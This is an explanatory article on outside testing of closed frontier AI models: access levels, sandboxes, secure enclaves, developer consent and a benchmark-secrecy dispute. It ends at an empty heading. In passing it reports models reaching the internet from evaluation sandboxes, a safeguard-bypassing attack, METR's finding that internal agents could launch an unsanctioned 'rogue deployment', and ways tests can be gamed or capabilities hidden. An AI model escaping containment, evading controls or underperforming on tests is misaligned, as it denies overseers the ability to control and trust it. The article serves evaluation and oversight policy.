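# Testing AI models in sandboxes and through access granted by the developer

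## What sandboxed and developer-granted testing are

Sandboxed testing and developer-granted testing let people outside an AI company examine a model the company keeps closed. In developer-granted testing, which policy writers also call developer-mediated access, an outside team can use the model only with the company's permission and on its terms. Sandboxed testing takes place inside an isolated computing environment. The two often occur together because a company that grants access usually has a say in where and how the team works. Before a closed model is released, outsiders learn almost everything they know about it through such testing, including whether it could help someone break into a computer network.

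### Why testing a closed model takes permission

A large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run, study and retrain the model. Developers of "open-weight" models post the file online for anyone to use. The companies behind the strongest models keep the file on their own servers. Their customers send and receive text through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers can test a good deal this way, but only on the versions for sale and only with the company's filters in place.

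Developers withhold the weights partly to protect an investment. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) list weights, architecture and training data among the things whose loss could compromise years of research spending. They wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, gives the rule of thumb that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

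The other reason is misuse. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model file is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Anyone who receives the file can retrain the model to remove its safety features or pass the file on, and the developer cannot take it back. Withholding part of the system does not help much either. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output released their chatbot DialoGPT without the code that produces text. The chatbot produced nothing without that code, but users who found substitute code online had a complete system.

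Developers guard some versions of a model more closely than others. An unreleased model may lack finished safeguards, and its abilities are a trade secret. In the sample contract terms at the end of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), even the text that an unreleased model produces counts as confidential. Models with their safeguards off are more sensitive still. Some, which companies often call "helpful-only", answer any request, including harmful ones, while others run without the usual filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators still want access because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task, and a determined attacker may find a way past the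 refusal.

So the versions that matter most for safety are the ones customers can't use. The essay *Model access for third-parties* introduces the term "model access gap" for the difference between what a company's employees can use and what outsiders can, and its author expects the gap may widen.

### Two kinds of sandbox

The word "sandbox" covers two things in this field, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

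A model sandbox is an isolated set of machines, with dummy targets and little or no internet access, meant to keep any damage the model does inside. Evaluators use sandboxes because they now have models write and run code, or attack a mock company network over hundreds of steps, as well as answer questions. Sandboxes do not always contain the model. OpenAI has reported incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during outside organisations' cyber evaluations.

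An evaluator enclosure limits what the people testing a model can see, copy or carry off. An ordinary API is a mild enclosure because the weights never leave the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues list stricter measures that other industries already use, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and escorted reading rooms on the company's premises. Hardware can also provide some of the protection through secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that its own operator cannot read. An embedded assessment instead places evaluators in the company's offices or gives them its internal systems. Shevlane suggested an arrangement without direct access, in which the outsider uploads an analysis tool and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results.

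The same test can need both a sandbox and developer-granted access, and the two then conflict. A team that wants to build its own mock network has to bring software into the sandbox, which exists partly to control what goes in and out. In European law, a "regulatory sandbox" is instead a scheme in which a public authority supervises companies while they develop and try out new systems.

### How far in the evaluator can see

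Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed three terms from software testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to ask the model a set of virology questions and grade its answers, or to write prompts by hand that try to get around its refusals.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals. A common one is the log-probability, which records how likely the model was to choose each next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose a model would write out one particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a chance of (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%, of never seeing it. An evaluator who can have the model score a given text can feed in the instruction y after the question x and add up

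log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which gives the one-in-10,000 figure from a single run. The catch is that the evaluator must already know what wording to look for, and the same instruction has many wordings.

White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs), the gradients (which show how a change in each weight would alter the result), and the freedom to retrain the model. This allows tests such as fine-tuning, in which the evaluator briefly trains the model further on examples of a hazardous task and checks whether an ability that safety training had hidden comes back.

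Casper and colleagues add a similar category, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters. They also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

Papers define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues, who also use three levels, count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and retraining with a custom objective as white-box. They class the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, as black-box access, whereas Hurel and colleagues place it one level deeper. Evaluators who report "grey-box access" should therefore also list what they could actually do.

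### Where the idea came from

Shevlane's 2022 solution to the weights problem was structured access, in which developers let people use a model without giving them the underlying information. Users interact with the model at arm's length, under limits on use and further limits that stop them from removing the first ones. The early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its servers, where it could approve users, monitor them and revoke their access. Shevlane mostly discussed customers and treated researchers as a special case. In response to the concern that structured access gives developers too much power, Shevlane suggested that governments could require them to give external researchers a minimum level of access, or that independent bodies could set the standards.

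Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access safety researchers need. They coded 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models through internal access; of the 18 by academics, one did, while ten used open models and five used an API. The search began from AI companies' own publications, so these counts are a poor measure of how much research each group does, but a better guide to how each group got access to models. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access decided which projects they took up.

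Missing information also led one author to attribute a model's behaviour to its training on human feedback, only to learn after publication that the model had apparently had no such training. Bucknall and Trager nevertheless found that querying alone was enough for many evaluations at the time. They proposed a "research API" that would add output probabilities, fine-tuning, stable access to older versions, sets of related models for comparison, and clearer information about the models.

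Both kinds of testing were already being discussed as policy options in June 2023, when five scholars from Stanford and Princeton responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. In their letter, hosted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023), they wrote that "the government should require all model developers to create programs for external researcher access". Because companies might not want to give meaningful access, for reasons of intellectual property or competition, they encouraged investigation of two strategies: sandboxes for testing in a contained environment, and developer-mediated access, where an evaluation goes ahead only if the provider consents. They cite Shevlane on consent and, on sandboxes, the regulatory sandboxes of the draft EU AI Act,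 which are not really test environments in either of the senses above.

The agency published its report in March 2024. A footnote to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) describes the comment as recommending mandated researcher access, "mediated by deployer consent and perhaps in the form of a sandbox". A neighbouring footnote uses "provider consent", which is closer to the original. The scholars had offered these arrangements as alternatives worth studying, but in the footnote they read as the design of the mandate.

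In that form, the recommendation is hard to make sense of, because a developer who may turn down every request is not under much of a mandate. The letter itself is easier to defend, since a law could require each company to run an access programme and leave it some say over whom to admit and when. But the scholars set no minimum and provide no appeal, so a company could open a programme, refuse everyone who mattered and still comply. Shevlane's legal minimum would close that gap, but access would then depend much less on the developer's consent.

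In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), another part of the same report, NTIA notes that commenters saw lack of access as one of the main barriers to accountability, and it gives government a role in "facilitating" access. Some commenters wanted far more, including the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which argued that auditors need to be able to simulate what a malicious actor could do with stolen weights.

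### Who does the testing

Nonprofits did much of the early work. METR measures the length and complexity of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, where a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave and why.

Governments have their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary testing agreements with developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects such institutes, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) names nine countries and the European Union as members. Among commercial firms, Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. The remaining testers are academics, and Bucknall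 and Trager's interviews suggest that they are the group that most often lacks access.

### One test, from request to report

A small nonprofit might want to know whether a model due for release in two months could break into a company's network unaided. It asks the developer for access, which the developer is not obliged to give. If the developer agrees, the team signs a non-disclosure agreement and shows that it can keep secrets. The developer may also pay the team. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

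Next, the developer chooses which version of the model to share. This can be a checkpoint, which is a copy saved partway through training, or the finished model, and either can have its safeguards on or off. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. The choice of version can leave the findings incomplete. UK AISI found a single attack pattern that bypassed the safeguards against malicious cyber requests in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reported fixing the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not test the final configuration itself.

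Our nonprofit would also like access to the model's raw chain of thought, the developer's internal results and plenty of computing power. It needs a good harness too, which is the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought and a set-up guide for Codex, its own coding agent. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex.

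These things affect the result. The same playbook cites a UK AISI exercise on a simulated network in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. A team with a tight quota would have underestimated the model. The developer also decides whether to keep a record of the team's queries, and that record would show it the test questions. OpenAI says it provides "zero-data retention" where evaluators need it.

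The developer also decides how long testing lasts. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that a team with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, and mostly finds the obvious problems. They concede that the developer may keep changing the model during a longer testing period, so that the team ends up testing a different version from the one that goes on sale.

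Last, the nonprofit writes its report and sends it to the developer. OpenAI's sample terms require assessors to get written approval before publishing. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's reviewers were checking for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions after their review. However, it told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that were based on non-public information.

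Releasing the model lifts only part of the restriction. The sample terms define a non-public model as any version the public does not have on the proposed date of publication. Once the model is on sale, our nonprofit could publish what it found using the public version. The results that answer the team's original question come from the version with safeguards turned off, which will probably never go on sale, so publishing them would still need the developer's approval. Another of OpenAI's sample clauses ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

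## The case for letting developers decide who tests and how

In that example the developer made nearly every decision, from whether to admit the nonprofit to what it could publish. Many people in the industry think this is about right, and the current US administration largely agrees. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) signed a voluntary safety accord. They wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (text reproduced in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each company promised to run internal controls, have a team check them, bring in an independent external auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump told reporters that the firms "understand that they have to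 self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

People who hold this view usually welcome outside testing, but they want the company to decide who tests, when, and with how much access. One reason is that the company's staff know its models well. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, writes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025): "Internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". An outside tester with a few weeks and an API account may blame the model for a fault in the test set-up, or miss a weakness the staff already know about.

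Another argument is about responsibility. If a released model does harm, customers, regulators and courts will hold the developer responsible, and rarely the evaluator, so it seems fair that the developer should control the testing. This is a better argument about who should decide on a release than about who should test. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a good reason to look for dangers, but it also has a reason to avoid a written record of dangers it knew about, because the record could be used in court. And the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model may lose far more than the company could pay.

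Defenders can also point to access that companies have granted voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release, though no law entitled it to that access. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, the British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the US institute.

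### What outside access can leak

The concern developers raise most often is security. Hurel and colleagues heard from 39 experts, some of them from the AI companies, in individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They grouped the risks into seven types. An attacker could steal a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or through "distillation", which means training another model on the first one's answers. An attacker could also learn enough about the training methods to build something similar, tamper with the model, or bypass its safeguards. The other three risks, which take less skill to exploit, are a sensitive file left exposed, an evaluator's password being stolen, and an account left open after the test has ended.

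Hurel and colleagues then rated how much each kind of access adds to each risk. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access. Sending the model questions and reading its answers rates high only for bypassing safeguards. It rates medium for theft, because distillation requires only the model's answers. Reading the model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals is the most dangerous, rating high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, access that outlasts the test and eventual use of the model to do harm.

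The ratings rest on expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of their real-world examples come from settings other than evaluation. OpenAI complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models through the ordinary API, and the man charged with stealing Google's AI trade secrets was a former employee. The example closest to evaluation is Meta's LLaMA model, which Meta sent to approved outside researchers in 2023. The full model, weights included, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. But Meta had given the researchers the model file, which testing through an API avoids. None of the examples shows an evaluator leaking a model while working through an API. This is only mildly reassuring, because companies disclose few incidents of any kind.

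For each risk, the framework pairs technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. Developers could keep weights in secure enclaves, block data exports, watermark the model's output so that copied text is traceable, and issue credentials that expire automatically. Both sides could log and review sessions and screen personnel. Contracts could require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and to tell the developer about any dangerous ability within a set number of hours, while protecting good-faith researchers from liability. Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to the developer and most of the rest to both parties. A small evaluator could not build an enclave around someone else's model, but this division means that the developer pays for most of the security and can cite unfinished safeguards as an excuse for delay.

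Their summary of recommendations opens with the warning "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". They say that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without what they need. They propose matching protections to each test, with shared standards for how developers grant, monitor and revoke access. This supports the developers' premise that the risks are real, but gives little support to a developer that cites those risks to turn evaluators away. Shared standards would also take some decisions away from individual companies.

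### How the industry would ration outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report describes how member companies use, or might use, outside assessors. One of the three functions it gives them is "confirmation", in which the outsider checks the developer's own work by rerunning a test, reviewing its design or tracing the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. If a developer reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill at autonomous AI research, an assessor might repeat the tests behind that finding. A reviewer might ask whether a set of "capture the flag" hacking puzzles measures the ability to attack real systems or only the ability to solve puzzles.

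"Robustness" means that the outsider brings different methods. METR and Apollo Research, for instance, each have their own tests. Robustness also includes attempts to break the safeguards. The last function, "supplementation", adds expertise that the company's staff lack, as when biosecurity specialists design a test that the company's engineers could not.

How much external testing a model gets depends on how near it is to a dangerous threshold, where the company will deploy it and what expertise the company already has. Targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but one that is close to or past a threshold might also need independent methods. A review of test design is most useful early, while the design can still change. Open-ended testing works best on a version close to release, so that the results don't reflect quirks of an unfinished model. Assessors should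 receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should show they can protect it before they get it.

Much of this is sensible, because few organisations can do the work well and giving every small update a full independent examination would waste their time. But the developer's own tests determine how near a threshold the model appears to be. If those tests miss an ability, the developer places the model far from the threshold and orders the lighter check, which starts from the same tests. A good review of the test design could still catch the mistake. Repeating the tests is less likely to, because the Forum says assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and a falsely low score would not appear to meet any of these criteria.

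The Forum also says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal processes. Few evaluators would disagree, since they lack both the staff and the knowledge to replace those processes. The disagreement is over whether a company may decide that a particular model needs no outside assessment.

### Charnock and colleagues' three levels

A developer that wants to calibrate access needs a way to describe the options. Charnock and colleagues divide what evaluators receive into access to the model, information about it, and time.

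Deeper access to a model makes tests more accurate but also increases the security risk. Black-box access before release lets an evaluator find obvious problems while the developer reveals little, though the results depend heavily on how well the evaluator writes prompts. Grey-box access allows better estimates, but log-probabilities can reveal the model's design. A model computes its scores for all possible next tokens from a shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough scores can work out how long that list is, which gives some indication of the model's size. White-box access allows the most thorough tests, but in principle it also helps an attacker recover some of the parameters. Providing that access through an API or on the company's premises reduces the danger.

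A developer can share four kinds of information with evaluators: what went into the training data, how it has set up the model for use, its internal test results, and its safeguards. It can disclose each in more or less detail. For internal tests, the least it can offer is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete transcripts, which might contain details about pathogens or ways around the safeguards. Even small disclosures can matter. If evaluators can read the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), they can better tell whether the model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because its instructions told it not to.

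Giving testers more time takes up the developer's staff hours and may delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that one kind of access can partly make up for another. For example, a team with little time needs fewer samples if it has log-probabilities. Extra documents help such a team less, because it won't have time to read them. Some kinds of access have no substitute, and they think a hidden backdoor would be very hard to find by querying the model, even with the full training data.

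They combine the three into Access Levels 1 to 3.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over sampling, and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, training with a custom objective, and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assurances about internal tests, outline and performance of safeguards | Adds methods of internal tests, tool configurations and sampling settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
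| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Benefit | Basic assurance; finds obvious weaknesses | More reliable measurement; harder tests of safeguards | Probably the most accurate assessment |
| Security cost | Misuse of versions without safeguards; leaked outputs | Also leaked design details and bypass methods | Also reverse engineering of the model |
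| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the EU code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access. Under the code, this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The match is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently. Researchers also do not yet use the levels consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopted them but put the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it at AL1.

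Charnock and colleagues still let developers pick the level of access, and say that companies can choose methods to suit their own priorities and need not give the same access for every release. But even the lowest level, AL1, requires more than some companies have given. The minimum is 20 business days, so the week that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had would fall short.

Outside evaluations also take up the developer's staff time. Someone has to set up the accounts, review the logs and answer the evaluators' questions, and the people who know how to do this may be busy with a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison for each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. They also recommend emerging standards such as AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, so that the two sides needn't negotiate every term from scratch.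 For security, they would supplement the expiring accounts and file logs with practices used elsewhere, such as giving evaluators access only to what their role needs, ensuring that no single person holds every permission, and blocking outside devices from the wireless network. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that is harder to manage with accounts and passwords.

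They think AL2 is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies today", because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards such as APIs, secure enclaves and non-disclosure agreements can probably handle whatever risk remains. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They also reason that since companies often pay for assessments no law requires, the benefits may outweigh the costs. That holds for the access companies have chosen to give, but it doesn't show that a company would gain from giving more. A company might well welcome a shallow test and refuse a deep one. Several of the precedents for these safeguards come from drug and financial regulation, where the inspector often has a legal right to be there.

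### What four companies agreed to in early 2026

The best evidence for the consent view is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape human control. Nobody could legally compel the companies to take part, and the agents included models unavailable to the public.

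The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR combined the results of its own tests with this information and public sources. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the capability tests included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

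METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them), then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which pieces of their non-public information could be published, and until then any of them could withdraw without an announcement. METR then wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the final text.

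METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust, and METR did not think they could have hidden a large one from an active company investigation. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

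The pilot went further than the usual test before release, which covers one model at the moment it goes on sale. Staff may have been using that model, or a stronger one, for some time by then. METR assessed the company, and can do so again on a schedule that doesn't depend on any release. It reported more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier outside evaluations. Companies that compete fiercely also gave METR a view of their strongest models in the same month, which let it describe the industry as a whole. A regulator might have had trouble getting that much so quickly.

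METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and the option to leave silently was one of the reasons.

### If the developer refuses or withdraws

Developers who control access can refuse testing, or agree and then withdraw when the results look bad. Defenders of consent can answer that developers and evaluators expect to deal with each other again. A company that refuses or cuts off an evaluator this year will find it harder to recruit good ones next year, and customers and officials will wonder what it was hiding. It will also lose the evaluator's help in finding flaws. When UK AISI found an attack that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI could work on the problem before more people discovered it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the September accord "should give people more confidence" in the technology, and a company that values that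 confidence risks losing it by blocking tests.

A small calculation, borrowed from the theory of repeated games, shows when this answer works. Suppose that by pulling out once, and so keeping a bad result out of print, the developer gains G. Its good standing is worth V in each later round, and it values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. If people find out, which happens with probability p, it loses that standing for good. Pulling out then pays when

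G > p · δV / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9 and people are certain to find out, hiding a result is worthwhile only if the result is worth more than nine rounds of good standing, which few are. If people notice only one withdrawal in ten, the result needs to be worth only more than nine-tenths of a round.

So the reply depends heavily on p, and the silent exit in METR's pilot pushed p towards zero for the public, because readers cannot tell a company that left from one that never joined. METR itself would know, and could refuse to work with the company again, but it needs access to these companies to do its work. It acknowledges that the wish to keep good relations shaped the process, including the offer of a silent exit. The offer may have helped persuade four cautious companies to try an exercise with no template, and all four stayed to the end. But because a company could leave without the public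 knowing, the pilot can't show that concern for its reputation would keep a company in.

There is better evidence that developers widen access for an evaluator that has earned some trust through repeated work with them. Companies had previously required METR to submit certain reports for approval, but the pilot agreements did not. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that by October 2026 Anthropic had given six METR staff roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started on a lower tier, and Anthropic said it would consider widening its access and publication rights after a first review. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic said it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship.

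Trust between firms normally grows this way, and it would be odd to expect a company to show its most sensitive systems to strangers on the first day. But this approach favours evaluators who already have access. A newcomer with an unwelcome method has no record, and can build one only if a developer gives it access. The developer's conduct is also much harder to judge than the evaluator's, because the public rarely hears about the requests the developer turned down.

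Public promises with dates make it easier to see when a company refuses. The September accord had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. If one of them has no auditor in January, people will notice. The pledges are still voluntary, though, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

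## The case for testing inside sealed computing environments

Supporters of sealed computing think engineers can remove much of developers' worry about leaks. A test program could run on the full model inside a machine that neither side can look into, and only the results would come out. The developer would keep its weights, and the evaluator could still run tests that need more than asking the model questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that secure infrastructure can make deeper scrutiny possible, though some trade-offs with security and efficiency remain. It also notes a gap between the infrastructure engineers could build and what companies use.

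### How an enclave runs a test

Most of these proposals rely on secure enclaves. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. An administrator at the cloud company who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

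An evaluator needs hardware attestation to learn what the machine is doing with its tests, because encryption doesn't reveal this. Attestation is a signed report from the chip on the software it is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the input. The chip signs the full set of hashes with its private key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

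The evaluator then compares the hashes with the ones it expects. To know which hashes are correct, it needs someone to compile the published source code and get exactly the same file, which engineers call a reproducible build. Without one, the evaluator learns that the enclave is running some fixed program but not which one. The evaluator also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

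In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, a test runs as follows:

1. One party rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
2. Both parties request the signed report and check it.
3. If they need to, they exchange mock versions of the model and the tests, so that each can write code that will work with the other's.
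4. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its encrypted questions and scoring code.
5. Each party reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the parties agreed should have them.

The fifth step is difficult because the code may also contain trade secrets. To protect them, each party can black out passages of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator wouldn't learn how the developer had arranged the calculations, but it would know that the hidden code couldn't copy its questions to another computer.

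Enclaves seem to slow models down very little. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% on Nvidia's H100 chip. Nvidia reports "minimal performance overheads" for its newer Blackwell chips when running Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. Both claims come from Nvidia, which sells the chips, and they cover ordinary use of a model, not the extra work of studying its internals.

### Why evaluators need secrecy too

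Debates about access usually concentrate on the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that the evaluator's secrets matter as much. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles swapped. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when

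P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅,

or in words, when each of them needs something that the other wants to hide. It is easy to see what the evaluator needs, such as activations or details of the training data. The developer has no obvious need to read the test questions. But it does want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

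Evaluators have good reasons to keep their test questions secret. If the questions end up in a model's training data, even by accident, the model may repeat memorised answers. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models they examined. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also be dangerous in themselves.

A test can give misleading results simply because the system's owner knows the scoring method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts cases into two groups, where the evaluator measures only the share of true cases it catches. The owner can raise that share by having the program flag far more cases, which also produces more false alarms. Their other example is Volkswagen, which sold cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position,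 speed, air pressure and engine running time. Outside the test, the cars' emission controls worked less well. Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without detailed knowledge of the test. An AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and runs the model on its own servers, so it wouldn't need to detect a test.

Developers could also cheat by making a model look less capable than it is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility that a developer who knows the test questions could train a model to do badly on them, which would hide a dangerous ability.

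Evaluators now rely mostly on the developer's promise not to keep records of their queries. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators could verify such a promise, and point to the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, who test closed models on a "semi-private" set and keep their fully private set off the developers' servers.

There are reasonable objections to secret tests. Nobody outside can check a hidden test for mistakes, so a poor one may stay in use for years. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could approve evaluators, and that evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive fields. Developers can also help evaluators who share their methods. After the team that became METR tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall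 and colleagues would rather give the evaluator more access and information, and accept that it will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. That approach would suit a team with several months better than one with a week.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute in January 2025 showed how much trust in a benchmark can depend on who has seen its questions. The research group Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the previous November. Because the problems were unpublished, many people assumed that no AI company had them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark. At about the same time, a new version of the benchmark's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems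 had not known about the funding.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it received just before the o3 announcement. Epoch was still finishing the holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get only the questions.

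Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the o3 score was legitimate, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own test on the holdout.

The critics complained that outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had cheated. None of these accounts contains evidence that it did. One of the contributing mathematicians asked how anyone could find out whether OpenAI had kept its word, even with a written agreement. Others pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by running the problems on many experimental versions of a model and developing the ones that score best.

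An enclave would have solved only part of this, because OpenAI had paid for the problems and could already read them. If Epoch had owned the problems, it could have tested o3 in an enclave without showing OpenAI the questions or solutions. The dispute is a strong argument for keeping tests secret from developers, but doing so here would have required a different contract and probably a different funder.

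### Two pilots

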